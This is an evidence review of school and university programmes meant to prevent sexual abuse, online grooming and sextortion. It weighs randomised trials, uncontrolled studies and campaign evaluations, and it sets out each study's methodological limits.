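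Even if the campaign did reduce abuse, the school lesson probably accounts for only part of the fall. The lesson, Safe Touches, is a single 50-minute workshop with puppets. Guastaferro and colleagues estimate that it reached 14,235 pupils, about 84% of the second-graders in those counties. Second-graders are only one of about eighteen year groups, so the lesson could hardly have produced a countywide fall within a year by itself. A year later, pupils still remembered what they had learned, but the study had no comparison group, and the researchers had chosen the six quiz questions on which earlier pupils had improved most.

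### A programme that reduced rape

The evidence that education can reduce sexual victimisation is much stronger for young adults. Senn, Eliasziw and colleagues (2015), in *Efficacy of a Sexual Assault Resistance Program for University Women*, randomly assigned first-year women aged 17 to 24 at three Canadian universities to a resistance programme or to a short session offering brochures on sexual assault. They analysed results for 893 women.

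The programme had four three-hour units, taught in groups of about nine. In the first unit, women practised judging the risk from male acquaintances and planning ways to reduce a man's advantages, such as isolation or alcohol. The second dealt with the emotional barriers to recognising danger from someone they knew and gave them practice in resisting verbal pressure. The third taught forceful verbal and physical resistance, including two hours of self-defence. The fourth covered sexuality and relationships, so that women could work out and express what they did want. The programme treated the perpetrator as entirely responsible for any assault. Most of the women (91%) attended at least three units.

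Over the following year, the women answered questions about specific events, without having to label any as rape or assault. Senn, Eliasziw and colleagues (2017) followed them for longer in *Secondary and 2-Year Outcomes of a Sexual Assault Resistance Program*, but asked only those who had enrolled in the trial's first year to complete the final survey at 24 months.

| Outcome | Brochures, 1 year | Programme, 1 year | Reduction at 1 year | Reduction at 2 years |
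|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed rape | 9.8% | 5.2% | 46% | 31% (not significant) |
| Attempted rape | 9.3% | 3.4% | 63% | 64% |
| Coercion | 13.9% | 10.5% | 24% (not significant) | 26% (not significant) |
| Attempted coercion | 22.6% | 14.5% | 36% | 36% |
| Non-consensual sexual contact | 39.1% | 25.8% | 34% | 30% |

For every 22 women who took the programme, one fewer was raped in the first year, though the true number could be anywhere from 12 to more than 160 women. At the trial's group size, with two facilitators per group, teaching 22 women takes about 56 hours of facilitators' time, not counting their training. The gap in completed rape between the groups was 4.6 percentage points after one year and 3.7 after two, so the benefit came early.

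The women knew which group they were in, so their answers could be biased. Those who had taken the programme might have under-reported rapes that they felt they should have been able to resist, but this is less likely because the programme reduced women's tendency to blame victims. Attempted rapes also fell, which suggests that the women were getting out of dangerous situations sooner. If the training had only helped them to fight off attacks already under way, completed rapes would have become attempted ones, and the number of attempts should have risen.

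Most earlier workshops for women students had no clear effect or one that faded within months, according to Senn and colleagues. Their own course was longer, with more practice and more emphasis on resisting more forcefully when a man persists. *An Internet-Delivered Sexual Assault Resistance Intervention for Undergraduate Women (The IDEA3 Trial)* reports that a later study at five universities, with a more diverse group of students, also found fewer completed rapes.

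### How far this applies to schools

The Canadian programme took twelve hours, about fourteen times as long as the Pennsylvania workshop. Its facilitators initially trained for ten days, and its students received course credit, gift cards and lottery tickets for taking part. The students were volunteers, and of 3,241 women assessed, 916 entered the trial. Schools have to teach every pupil, including those who don't want to be there, and many pupils are too young for frank discussion of sex. The South African trial of self-defence lessons for schoolgirls can't show whether the approach works as well at that age, because of problems with its interviewers and the loss of some clusters.

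Much of what the women practised also works only in the same room as the man. Physical resistance and leaving a party do not help a woman against someone who already has a picture of her. Other parts of the programme could carry over to lessons about online threats, especially the focus on people the victim knows and likes, and repeated practice at refusing someone who keeps asking. This is an inference from the programme's design, because the trial did not test the parts separately.

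The results for coercion are the most relevant to grooming and sextortion. Senn and colleagues defined coercion as obtaining sex through pressure or manipulation, such as threatening to end the relationship. It was the only outcome that the programme did not significantly reduce in the first year, although attempted coercion fell by more than a third. Senn and colleagues suggest that coercion is more common in longer relationships, whereas the programme concentrated on acquaintances and new partners. A young person who has been groomed for months may also feel that she is in a relationship, and a lesson about recognising a suspicious newcomer would come too late.

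Researchers have planned a randomised trial, IDEA3, of an internet-delivered version for undergraduate women. It should help show how much of the benefit remains when participants are not in the same room.

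## Online safety courses and lessons on grooming

Most schools that teach about online grooming do so within a broader course on online safety, alongside passwords, privacy, scams and cyberbullying. Researchers have tested these courses far less often than lessons on sexual abuse, and have mostly measured what pupils know and how confident they feel. A few Spanish teams have also asked pupils whether adults had approached them for sex online, and how they responded.

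### A randomised trial of Google's course

Be Internet Awesome is Google's free course for children aged 8 to 12. Its five lessons teach children to share carefully, look out for fakes, protect their passwords, be kind, and talk to someone when in doubt. Teachers use worksheets, discussion and role-play, and pupils play online games that cover the same points.

In the 2018–19 school year, researchers paired similar American primary schools and randomly chose one of each pair to teach the course while the other waited. They had written to about 5,000 schools, and 19 replied. After withdrawals and lost records, they compared 1,072 pupils in 14 schools six to twelve weeks after the lessons ended.

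The course roughly doubled the odds that a pupil could define "catfishing" (posing as someone else online) and "digital footprint", and could pick out the signs of a safe website. It made no clear difference to whether they could define "hacker" or "trolling". Pupils who took the course were also more likely to say they knew what to do if someone was mean to them online or if they saw something upsetting.

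Pupils' self-reported behaviour did not measurably improve. They were no more careful with privacy settings or pictures of other people, no more civil online, and no more likely to ask a parent for help. The odds of admitting to harassing someone online were nearly twice as high in the schools that taught the course, though a gap that large would turn up by chance about one time in thirteen if the course had no effect.

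The result on asking parents matters most for protection, because much of the advice in these courses depends on children telling an adult. But it is a weak test, because the survey asked whether pupils had sought a parent's help in the past month, and a child who had no problems that month had no reason to ask.

The trial also had too few schools to detect modest effects. Pupils in the schools that taught the course were more likely to have their own phones and social media accounts at the start, and two of the schools waiting for the course taught their own online safety lessons. Many of the children did not yet post anything, so they had little privacy behaviour to improve. None of the outcomes concerned sexual messages or contact with adults.

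### The evidence for Common Sense Media's lessons

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that advises families and schools on technology, publishes another widely used course. *LSE – Common Sense Digital Citizenship Curriculum Evaluation* (Abades-Barclay and Banaji, 2024), a study funded by the British government, tested 215 pupils aged 6 to 16 in four schools in and around London and Essex, before and after six weeks of lessons from the course. The tests used invented situations involving topics such as misinformation, cyberbullying and plagiarism with AI. Scores rose in every school and age group.

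Abades-Barclay and Banaji also observed lessons and interviewed teachers, but they list no comparison group. Some of the rise may therefore have come from taking the test twice, as perhaps happened in the Malaysian study of sexual abuse lessons. There seems to be no randomised trial of the Common Sense course.

Common Sense Media's *Media Literacy Education Works* nevertheless describes the course as "proven incredibly effective" and cites the 2023 London evaluation as evidence that such teaching works. In August 2025, Common Sense Media released a new curriculum for pupils up to eighth grade, which it presented as more than an update (Common Sense Media, 2025). Schools that adopt it are therefore relying on an uncontrolled study of the earlier lessons.

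### Small studies in Korea and Thailand

*Effect of a digital sexual violence prevention education program* (Oh and Ahn, 2025) tested four weekly 40-minute lessons in Korea on topics including grooming and sharing pictures without consent. All 47 pupils were fifth-graders at the same school. Their class teachers drew sealed envelopes to assign two classes to the lessons and two to ordinary health education.

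Average knowledge scores rose from 5.96 to 6.81 out of 7 in the classes that had the lessons, and from 5.85 to 6.10 in the others. Pupils who had the lessons also felt more confident about stepping in as bystanders. However, Oh and Ahn tested only for improvement (a one-sided test), which makes statistical significance easier to reach. With the usual two-sided test, the gain in knowledge would still have been significant at the 5% level, but the gain in confidence would not.

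The lessons made no significant difference to what Oh and Ahn call self-protection behaviour, which they measured with three right-or-wrong questions. Pupils averaged 2.7 or 2.8 out of 3 before the lessons, so their scores could hardly rise. Even a clear gain would have shown only that more pupils knew the right answers.

The Thai results look better. Santre and Pumpaibool (2022), in *Effects of Blended Learning Program for Cyber Sexual Harassment Prevention*, recruited 112 tenth-grade girls who had all been sexually harassed online in the previous six months. Half of them took a twelve-week course, with a 90-minute class each week and activities in a private Facebook group. They practised managing emotions, seeking help and supporting one another, and worked on habits of thought such as blaming themselves.

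Girls who took the course improved on knowledge, attitudes, intentions, coping and the amount of harassment they reported, compared with the other girls. These differences remained two months after the course ended. The gains in knowledge and coping were small. Knowledge scores, for example, rose from 6.61 to 7.41.

The fall in harassment is harder to interpret. The questionnaire covered the past six months, so when the girls answered it at the end of the twelve-week course, more than half of that period was before the course began. The girls who took the course also all attended one school, and the comparison girls all attended another. If the first school had disciplined a group of harassers that term, the resulting fall would have looked like an effect of the course.

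### Safety.net

Safety.net, a Spanish programme for pupils aged 11 to 14, is much longer, with sixteen one-hour sessions. The sessions on digital skills cover topics such as privacy and false profiles. Others cover cyberbullying, sexting, grooming, abuse by a boyfriend or girlfriend, compulsive phone use, gaming and gambling. In the last few, pupils practise coping and helping others. One session is on grooming, although later sessions return to earlier material. The pupils' own teachers run the course after about 30 hours of online training.

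Ortega-Barón, González-Cabrera and colleagues (2021), in *Safety.Net*, piloted the programme with 165 pupils, without randomising them. The first Covid lockdown prevented teachers from giving the final module, and pupils completed the last questionnaire at home. Ortega-Barón, Machimbarrena and colleagues (2024), in *Efficacy of a multi-risk internet prevention program*, then studied the full course with 726 pupils in five Spanish regions. They paired classes but do not report choosing at random which class took the course.

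Both studies used a questionnaire with ten questions about sexual requests from adults and the pupil's own sexual contact with adults online. Scores can range from 0 to 30, and most pupils score 0.

| Average score for requests from adults and contact with them | Pupils | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, took the course | 120 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Pilot, comparison | 45 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| Larger study, took the course | 450 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
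| Larger study, comparison | 276 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

In both studies, scores fell among pupils who took the course and rose in the comparison group. Both differences were statistically significant but small. In the larger study, the difference explained about 1% of the variation in scores.

The course may not explain all of the change. When averages are this low, a few pupils can shift them. The comparison group's average of 0.51 in the pilot amounts to about 23 points across 45 pupils, which could come from two or three pupils in serious trouble. In both studies, the comparison group also started with the lower score, so some of the change may be unusually high and low scores moving back towards the average.

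The groups in the larger study differed in other ways. About half of the pupils who took the course were in the last year of primary school, versus a quarter of the comparison group, and adults approach older pupils more often. Ortega-Barón and colleagues adjusted for age but could not adjust for differences they had not measured. Parents had to sign a form before a child could take the course, whereas comparison pupils took part unless their parents objected. Parents who return forms may supervise their children more closely.

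Even if the effect is real, the combined score does not show how the course worked. Lower scores could mean that fewer adults approached these pupils, perhaps because the pupils had made their accounts private. They could also mean that pupils responded less often.

In the larger study, scores for being cyberbullied by classmates, compulsive internet use and fear of being without a phone also fell among pupils who took the course. In the comparison group, these scores either rose or fell much less. Pupils who took the course reported a smaller rise in online abuse by a partner, but that result came from about 80 pupils and was borderline significant. The course had no significant effect on sexting, on bullying others or abusing a partner online, or on gaming and gambling problems.

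It is odd that the number of victims fell without a clear fall in the number of bullies. The course may have taught pupils to block people and stay out of quarrels, and bullying may have fallen too little to detect. Pupils may also have answered differently after a term of lessons on the subject. Ortega-Barón and colleagues conclude that the course needs more about the aggressor's role, since it concentrated on victims.

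Knowledge improved, but less on grooming than on some other subjects. The share of pupils who correctly answered a question about the meaning of sexting rose from 31% to 74%. When asked whether grooming means impersonating someone to harass others, 6% correctly said no before the course and 31% did afterwards. Pupils can recognise a manipulative adult without knowing the word "grooming", but they need to know what it means when they search for help or read a poster about it.

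### When victimisation falls in both groups

A German trial shows that a fall in victimisation can be misleading without a comparison group. In *Internet-Based Prevention of Re-Victimization for Youth with Care Experience (EMPOWER-YOUTH)*, Wagner, Emmerich and van Noort (2024) describe a programme they designed for people aged 14 to 21 who had lived in foster families, institutions or adoptive homes. Many had already suffered abuse, and 64% reported some form of sexual victimisation in their lives.

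The programme's six online modules, each about 45 minutes long, covered managing emotions, self-worth, recognising risk, and setting limits offline and online. Psychologists sent each participant written feedback within two working days. Young people in care had told the designers they were tired of stigma, so the last module treated participants as experts who could help others, and they received a coach's certificate at the end.

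Wagner and colleagues randomly assigned 163 people to the programme or a waiting list. Eighteen weeks after the first survey, they compared how often participants had experienced any of a long list of harms in the past three months, including crime, maltreatment, bullying and sexual abuse. The average score fell by 25% in the programme group (from 5.95 to 4.45) and by 24% on the waiting list (from 3.91 to 2.98). Cyberbullying, measured separately, also fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them.

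Without the waiting-list comparison group, the programme would have appeared to cut victimisation by a quarter. People may sign up for such a programme during a bad period, and their lives often improve afterwards whether or not they take part.

The programme led participants to see "thrill-seeking" and "rebellious" behaviour as riskier, but those categories include activities such as martial arts, skipping school and smoking. Their rating of the category that included talking to strangers did not change. Wagner and colleagues concluded that raising awareness of risk was not enough, particularly as about half of the participants had marked symptoms of depression or post-traumatic stress. They recommend the programme only as an addition to treatment.

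The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Wagner and colleagues needed 156 people at follow-up and had 107 (49 from the programme group and 58 from the waiting list). Still, the null result is more informative than the one for Google's course because the participants were at high risk, the programme took several hours and included individual written feedback from psychologists, and the researchers chose victimisation as their main outcome in advance.

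### Lessons on cyberbullying

The evidence on cyberbullying is the main reason to think classroom teaching can change what happens to pupils online. It is a better guide to abuse among pupils than to grooming by adults, since lessons rarely reach those adults. The 44 randomised trials that Shi and colleagues reviewed showed small reductions in both bullying and victimisation. Some large non-randomised studies fit the same pattern. In *Asegúrate*, Del Rey, Ortega-Ruiz and Casas (2019) followed 4,779 Spanish pupils, some of whose teachers had built lessons on cyberbullying into the ordinary timetable. Involvement in cyberbullying, as victim or bully, rose among pupils without the lessons and fell among those who had them.

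*Effects of Intervention Program Prev@cib on Traditional Bullying and Cyberbullying* reports a similar contrast for another Spanish programme, which had a smaller effect on cyberbullying than on ordinary bullying. When an existing programme is adapted for online use, its offline results may therefore overstate its effect online.

Reviews can also make the evidence for a programme look stronger than it is. *Family and Educational Strategies for Cyberbullying Prevention*, a systematic review from 2022, calls Safety.net effective in reducing and preventing cyberbullying, based on its pilot. In that pilot, victims' scores rose in both groups, from 1.69 to 2.32 with the course and from 2.42 to 3.77 without it, and the difference between the two rises was not statistically significant. The later, larger study did find a reduction, but it had not been published when the review came out. Anyone using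 a review to choose a programme should check the original result for the outcome they care about.

### A 40-minute lesson on grooming

The Spanish trial discussed in earlier sections is the most direct test so far of whether a lesson changes how young people respond to adults online. Calvete and colleagues contacted 20 schools in the Basque province of Bizkaia, and five took part. In autumn 2020, 856 pupils aged 11 to 17 took a lesson of about 40 minutes on classroom computers. The researchers randomly assigned pupils within each class to a lesson on grooming (397 pupils) or on another topic (459 pupils).

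Calvete and colleagues had reason to think that young people lacked basic facts about grooming. They cite an earlier Spanish survey in which 77% of minors did not know that grooming counts as sexual abuse, and 59% did not know that it happens to boys too. One in four thought that groomed minors were responsible because they had let themselves be deceived. Young people who believed more of these myths also received more sexual requests from adults, although that does not show that the myths put them at risk.

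The lesson began with films, facts and real accounts by other teenagers. In one film, a 14-year-old girl grows close to someone she believes is a boy of about her age. He is a man in his thirties, and he abuses her when they meet. Pupils wrote about the risks and what they would say to someone their own age to stop the same thing happening. Finally, they said what they would do if an adult approached them with sexual material, and received advice on preventing and coping with such situations.

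Asking pupils to advise someone else is a common technique in brief programmes for teenagers. It makes them work out the argument for themselves and treats them as people with something to offer. One limitation of the film is that it teaches pupils to suspect a stranger with a false identity, when many offenders are people the child already knows.

The other pupils had a lesson of the same length on coping with online aggression from other young people, based on the idea that people can change. This is a stricter comparison than a waiting list because both groups had the same time, attention and encouragement. It also makes it harder for pupils to guess what the researchers hope to find.

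All the pupils answered questions a week before the lesson, then three and six months after it. Depending on the survey, 12.9% to 15.4% reported a sexual request from an adult, and 6.4% to 7.2% reported responding sexually, for example by talking about sex or sending a picture. Girls received more requests, with 21.2% reporting one in the first survey.

Pupils who had taken the lesson knew somewhat more than those who had not throughout, although their scores fell between three and six months. Calvete and colleagues suggest that classmates may have narrowed the gap by talking to each other about the lesson.

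### How to read the main result

For the main finding, the researchers checked whether each pupil reported more sexual contact with adults in the surveys where they also reported more requests from adults. They expressed this link as a slope. A slope of zero means that sexual contact stays the same however many requests arrive, and a positive slope means that it rises with requests.

The slope relating requests to responses was 0.23 in the comparison group, so more requests clearly went with more responses. In the group that had the grooming lesson it was 0.07, which is too close to zero to distinguish from no link. The difference between the slopes was statistically significant (p = 0.015). The researchers had transformed the scores because most pupils scored zero, so a slope of 0.23 does not mean that 23% of pupils responded.

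Suppose that two girls, one in each group, get no messages from adults in the autumn but get messages from several in the spring. The result suggests that the girl who had the lesson is more likely than the girl in the comparison group to ignore the messages and less likely to have had sexual conversations by the spring, which is what a grooming lesson should achieve.

But sexual contact with adults did not fall significantly more over time in the lesson group than in the comparison group. Calvete and colleagues conclude that the lesson's only benefit was in how pupils responded to requests. The lesson could have had this benefit without a detectable fall overall, because so few pupils received requests. Suppose each group had 400 pupils, of whom 56 received a request and 28 would respond without the lesson. If the lesson prevented a third of those responses, 19 pupils would respond instead.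 That would be worthwhile for the nine young people, but a trial of this size could not reliably distinguish the difference from chance.

Other explanations are possible, though. Pupils who have just written about the dangers of sexual contact with adults may be less willing to admit to it, but just as willing to say that an adult asked. That would weaken the link between requests and reported contact even if nobody behaved differently. The link could also weaken because pupils with few requests report more contact, rather than because pupils with many requests report less. A clear overall fall in reported contact would have helped to settle the question.

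The model also pooled all three surveys, including the one before the lesson. If the two groups differed at the start in how often pupils responded to requests, that difference would have become part of the apparent effect. Random assignment makes a large difference unlikely, but only about 110 to 130 of the 856 pupils reported a request in any one survey, and chance differences are more likely in small groups.

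Another reason for caution is that Calvete and colleagues registered the trial to test the lesson on peer aggression, which served as the comparison in this analysis. The grooming study was a secondary analysis, so the registration does not show that they chose the link between requests and responses as their main measure before they saw the data. However, they had already used that measure in two pilot studies, which they submitted for publication before the trial started, so it is less likely that they picked it because it gave the best result.

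The schools may not have been typical either. Fifteen of the 20 schools the researchers contacted did not take part, and about 40% of the pupils' parents worked in scientific and intellectual professions, roughly twice the share in Spain as a whole.

### The pilots that came before it

The two pilots used a different kind of lesson, with less content on grooming. *Effects of a Brief Preventive Intervention in Cyberbullying and Grooming in Adolescents* (Calvete, Cortazar and colleagues, 2021) starts from the problem that teenagers resist adults who try to change their behaviour. It cites a meta-analysis in which anti-bullying programmes worked up to early adolescence but lost their effect among older teenagers.

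Their lesson took pupils through three activities in about an hour, without anyone telling them directly what to do. The pupils first chose the values that mattered most to them and explained why. This exercise, known as self-affirmation, tends to make people less defensive about unwelcome advice. They then read evidence that people can change, along with stories by other teenagers who had regretted something they did online, including two about sexual requests and sexting. Finally, they wrote advice for future pupils.

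The first pilot randomly assigned 339 pupils to this lesson, a version in which they wrote about values they did not care about, or puzzles and arithmetic. The second compared the full lesson with the puzzles among 214 pupils. Both followed pupils for only a month.

| Study | Pupils | Last follow-up | Link between requests and responses, comparison | Link, lesson | Significant overall effect on responses? |
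|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pilot | 339 | 1 month | 0.50 | 0.26 | No |
| Second pilot | 214 | 1 month | 0.09 | −0.24 | No |
| Grooming lesson | 856 | 6 months | 0.23 | 0.07 | No |

The slopes are not comparable between studies because the researchers analysed the data differently each time. In all three studies, however, the link was significantly weaker among pupils who had the lesson, and none showed a significant overall effect on sexual contact with adults. This agreement is more persuasive than a single result, but all three studies could share the same flaw, since they would show this pattern if pupils became reluctant to admit their responses.

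In the second pilot, the average score for sexual contact with adults rose from 0.20 to 0.30 among pupils who had the lesson and stayed at 0.29 among the others. Calvete and colleagues point out that adults had approached the lesson group more often in the second survey, so its responses had risen less than the increase in requests would predict. That may be right, but the averages are very imprecise. Even if the lesson weakened the link between requests and responses, the pilot provides no evidence that fewer children had sexual contact with an adult.

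It is also unclear which part of the lesson mattered. In the first pilot, the link was significantly weaker than in the puzzle group only among pupils who wrote about their own values, but the two versions of the lesson did not differ significantly from each other. In the 2022 trial, the comparison group's lesson was also built on the idea that people can change. If that idea helps pupils to resist adults, the trial may have understated the benefit of the grooming lesson.

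No other team seems to have repeated the 2022 trial, the only trial that the 2026 review of grooming research cites in support of lessons. The Spanish studies also come from a small group of researchers, which is normal in a young field. Joaquín González-Cabrera worked on the pilots and both Safety.net studies. Manuel Gámez-Guadix co-wrote the 2022 trial and helped to develop both the lesson it tested and the questionnaire that all these studies used. A weakness in that questionnaire would affect every result.

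### Choosing a course on this evidence

A well-taught course will probably improve what pupils know about online risks for at least a few months, and it may make them more confident. The only evidence that courses change how pupils behave towards adults online comes from Spain, and no study has convincingly shown that courses reduce the number of children who are abused.

For a school that has to teach about grooming anyway, the 40-minute Spanish lesson is the best-supported choice. It was tested in a randomised trial with a six-month follow-up, its materials are online, and it needs no specialist teacher. When the pandemic kept the research assistants away, three of the five schools ran it themselves after the researchers explained the steps in detail. A school elsewhere would have to translate it and replace the examples, and should add cases in which the adult is someone the pupil already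 knows.

It is less clear whether a longer course is worth the time. According to *Youth Internet Safety Programs* (2022), from the Crimes against Children Research Center (CCRC) at the University of New Hampshire, prevention research favours active lessons that teach skills and allow enough time for learning. But a review of anti-bullying programmes, cited by Calvete and colleagues, found that length made no difference. Studies of online safety courses cannot settle the question, because those of the longest courses, in Thailand and Spain, reported the most benefits but had the weakest comparison groups.

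Schools that already run a proven programme on bullying or healthy relationships could add online material to it instead of buying a separate course. Pupils would then practise refusing, seeking help and supporting a friend in one programme. This is sensible, particularly for harm between pupils, but it is inferred from results on bullying.

Researchers could test grooming lessons much more thoroughly than they have. *Middle School Effects of the Dating Matters® Comprehensive Teen Dating Violence Prevention* describes an American trial that randomly assigned 46 middle schools in four cities to one of two programmes against dating violence, and also measured bullying and cyberbullying. A team that had not written the lesson could run a grooming trial on that scale and name its main outcome in advance. The most useful outcome would be the share of all pupils who had sexual contact with an adult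 online, including pupils who did not remember how many adults had asked.

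## Preparing young people for sextortion

Lessons on grooming have to prepare pupils for a relationship that may develop over months. Financial sextortion is much faster, and victims often realise what is happening only when the threat arrives. A lesson can try to keep young people from being threatened or teach them what to do if they are, but advice that serves one aim can undermine the other.

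### What happens to the victim

A boy gets a message from an account that seems to belong to a girl about his age. They chat, she flirts, and she may ask him to move to a private messaging app. NCMEC says many offenders now switch apps sooner, which makes cases harder to detect. She then suggests swapping nude pictures. IWF analysts, who see some of the conversations that victims submit, say the tone changes rapidly once he sends one. The offender demands money and threatens to send the picture to people the boy knows. Boys regularly receive a collage of the picture, their own face and their list of contacts, with text accusing them of a sexual crime, which gives them reason to fear the police as well as the blackmailer.

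In Thorn's *Sexual Extortion & Young People* (2025), 285 victims answered questions about the first time they were sextorted as minors. Offenders demanded money from 22% of them (36% of the boys and men, 13% of the girls and women), but more often wanted further sexual pictures (39%) or a meeting (31%). About a third of the victims knew the offender in person, usually as a current or former partner or someone from school.

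| | Offender the victim knew only online (177 victims) | Offender the victim knew in person (99 victims) |
|---|---|---|
| Demanded more sexual pictures | 38% | 41% |
| Demanded money | 25% | 17% |
| Demanded that the victim stay in or return to a relationship | 19% | 36% |
| Began the threats within a day of getting the picture | 29% | 7% |
| Carried out a threat, as far as the victim knew | 8% | 33% |

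The figures on speed cover only the 121 victims in these groups who had knowingly sent a picture. Among LGBTQ+ teenagers, 36% had been victims, compared with 18% of others, though only 77 LGBTQ+ teenagers took the survey. About one victim in six was 12 or younger, so a first lesson at 14 would be too late for some.

### Advice for before the threat

The simplest advice is not to send sexual pictures. In Thorn's sample, 44% of victims had knowingly sent the picture the offender used against them, and 52% said they had not. Some offenders had hacked an account, passed off someone else's picture as the victim's (23%) or made a fake with AI (13%). The advice might have helped somewhat more than 44%, because 32% of victims said the offender had saved a disappearing message, and some of them may not have counted sending one as sharing.

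Among those who had knowingly sent a picture, 53% said the recipient had pressured them or made them feel bad, 48% had trusted the recipient to keep it private, and 45% saw it as a normal part of dating. A warning that pictures can spread does little to help a girl who already knows this and trusts her boyfriend. Practice in refusing someone who keeps asking, as in the Canadian programme for university women, fits her situation better.

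Lessons also teach pupils to recognise how offenders approach victims. NSPCC's *Childline data reveals boys are most vulnerable to ‘sextortion’* advises young people to be wary of new friends who rush them into private apps, seem too good to be true or make excuses for not video calling. This advice fits typical financial sextortion, but not the cases of the third of victims who knew the offender in person. Childline also ran a campaign in which two influencers were asked to work out which of four accounts was real, though all four were fake. This may help reduce overconfidence. In Thorn's survey, some of the young people who thought they could never be victims said this was because boys were not targets, or because they themselves were not stupid.

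Nobody seems to have tested whether such warnings reduce sextortion. The closest evidence is the 40-minute Spanish lesson, after which pupils seemed less likely to respond to sexual requests from adults. The lesson covered only requests from adults, but 38% of the victims in Thorn's sample said another minor had threatened them. Schools can't rely on platforms to block offenders' approaches either. AP's *As teen sextortion surges, US tech companies' choices make abuse harder* (2026) reports that recent changes by technology companies have not stopped the surge.

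### Advice for after the threat

Charities and police forces largely agree on what a victim should do. *What Sextortion Offenders Hope Young People Never Hear*, an article by a former law enforcement officer for the British sexual health charity Brook, gives the usual advice, which is to tell someone immediately, not pay, send nothing more, save the messages, and let a trusted adult help report it. There seems to be no study of whether victims who had learned this advice were more likely to follow it. Some of the advice is also better supported by evidence than the rest.

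The advice not to pay rests mainly on the experience of hotlines and police, who say that paying rarely ends the blackmail. The survey evidence is weak. Fight the New Drug, an American group that campaigns against pornography, summarises an older survey in which 68% of victims who complied said the threats then became more frequent. But fewer than one in ten victims in surveys from 2016 and 2017 had faced a demand for money, so if the older survey was similar, most had complied in other ways, such as sending more pictures. There is also no matching figure for victims who refused, so the survey cannot show whether complying made a difference. In Thorn's 2025 sample, only about 20 victims had paid, too few to show what paying leads to. The advice is still sensible, because paying shows the offender that the victim is able and willing to pay.

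A lesson can also give pupils a reason to refuse an offender's demands. Just 8% of victims who knew the offender only online were aware that he had carried out any threat. Some victims may not have found out, and others had complied, so a teacher can say that these offenders often don't follow through, but not that they never do.

Many victims stop contact without being taught to. In Thorn's sample, 44% blocked the offender and 22% deleted an app from their phone. Deleting the conversation can make it harder for investigators to trace the offender, so lessons need to teach young people to take screenshots before blocking. Blocking does not always end the harassment, since some offenders continue through other accounts or apps.

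Thorn reports that 16% of victims never told anyone, but that figure includes only those who did nothing or ignored the threat. It leaves out, for example, a boy who blocked the blackmailer and told nobody. Since 47% of victims sought support offline, including the 23% who told their parents, the share who told nobody is between 16% and 53%. Telling someone brings comfort and practical help, but it doesn't always stop the threats, and some people respond by blaming the victim.

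Removal services let a victim act without telling anyone they know. Users of Report Remove open a Childline account, which doesn't require them to identify themselves, and submit up to 50 pictures or videos. IWF analysts check whether the material is illegal and, as with Take It Down, share its digital fingerprint with internet companies. A victim can do this before the offender has posted anything, which weakens the threat, but the offender can still send the picture through a service that doesn't check for these fingerprints. More than 4,000 young people have used Report Remove since 2021, but there seems to be no follow-up study of how often the threats stopped or the pictures stayed offline.

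### What two campaigns measured

Fearless, the youth service of the British charity Crimestoppers, ran a campaign about sextortion in Scotland with the Scottish Government and the police. It lasted four weeks from November 2024 and five weeks from February 2025, mainly as short videos on TikTok, Snapchat and Instagram. Fifty-two people aged 13 to 20 helped to design it, according to Crimestoppers' *Sextortion Phase 1 & 2 Evaluation*. Most did not recognise the word "sextortion", though they all knew "blackmail". They thought teenage girls were the most likely victims. Most said they would tell an adult, but had little confidence that the adult would know what to do.

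This research was useful for designing a campaign, but the evaluation afterwards was much weaker. The adverts appeared 15.6 million times and led to about 98,000 website visits, or six per thousand appearances. Crimestoppers then surveyed the professionals who had attended its webinar or launch event, and 59 replied, although the webinar alone had an audience of 399. All but two said the campaign had improved their knowledge, and about 22 had since discussed sextortion with young people they worked with. Crimestoppers did not measure what young people learned, intended or did.

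Think Before You Share, a campaign that IWF ran for six weeks in June and July 2024, had a larger evaluation. The campaign aimed to help teenagers resist pressure to send nude pictures and to discourage them from sharing other people's. It dealt with sextortion only indirectly. In early 2025, the university researchers who had helped plan it surveyed 573 teenagers and 774 adults. Only 28.9% of respondents had seen the campaign, according to IWF, so the researchers showed everyone the adverts and website during the survey and asked for their views straight afterwards.

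In a survey about an Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) campaign, 88% of respondents understood more about the risks of children sharing nude pictures, and 89% of teenagers said they would think before sharing a picture of themselves. *Talk about awkward*, an article by Colley, one of the researchers, calls it the most effective campaign in the IWF's history. But the 88% includes parents and teachers, and about a fifth of the teenagers did not answer the question about sharing pictures of themselves.

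The wording of that question is a bigger problem. Teenagers had to say whether they agreed that "because of the campaign" they would think before sharing. A girl who would never have sent a picture has no good answer, because disagreeing makes her sound careless and agreeing credits the campaign with something she already did. The researchers also had no answers from before the campaign for comparison. Some of the lessons were clearly not new, since 90% of respondents said they knew it was illegal for children to send each other such pictures.

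A comparison group would have helped with both problems. The researchers could have shown a random half of the teenagers something unrelated, then asked everyone how likely they were to send a picture, without mentioning the campaign. This would have been easy, since most of the teenagers first saw the campaign in the survey, but it would still have measured only their intentions.

### What a rise in reports means

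Campaigns often point to a rise in calls to a helpline or reports to a removal service. Such a rise can mean more victims, a larger share of victims coming forward, or both. For this reason, Childline has mixed feelings about the latest rise, its director, Shaun Friel, says in IWF's *Nine reports a week from UK children facing online ‘sextortion’* (2026).

Colley cites a 44% increase in reports to Report Remove in 2024 as evidence that Think Before You Share raised awareness. However, the 44% covers the whole year, and reports rose faster, by 66%, in the year after the campaign. IWF thinks its work with police and schools probably contributed to the later increase.

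Web traffic is better evidence for the campaign. In the eight weeks from 17 June 2024, visits to Report Remove were nearly 37% higher than in the previous two months, and most of the increase appears to have come through the campaign's own website. A rise in abuse could not easily explain why visitors came through that site. The number of users aged 13 to 15 who reached the first step of making a report rose by 90%. But some may have been curious rather than in trouble, and they may not have gone on to make a report.

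Sextortion also grew as a share of the reports that IWF confirmed as illegal imagery, from 23% in 2024 (about 150 cases) to 34% in 2025 (394 cases). All other confirmed reports rose by about 58%. If publicity had increased all reports by the same proportion, there would have been only about 230 sextortion cases in 2025. So either the crime grew, or publicity specifically reached its victims, as campaigns like Fearless and Childline's were trying to do. According to IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*, the 2026 count had already passed the 2025 total by October, and 95% of the reports involved boys.

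American figures are even harder to interpret, because most sextortion reports to NCMEC come from companies. Company reports rise when reporting laws change and may fall when offenders move to encrypted apps. Reports from the public are a better measure of help-seeking, since 94% of those whose source NCMEC knows come from the victim or a parent.

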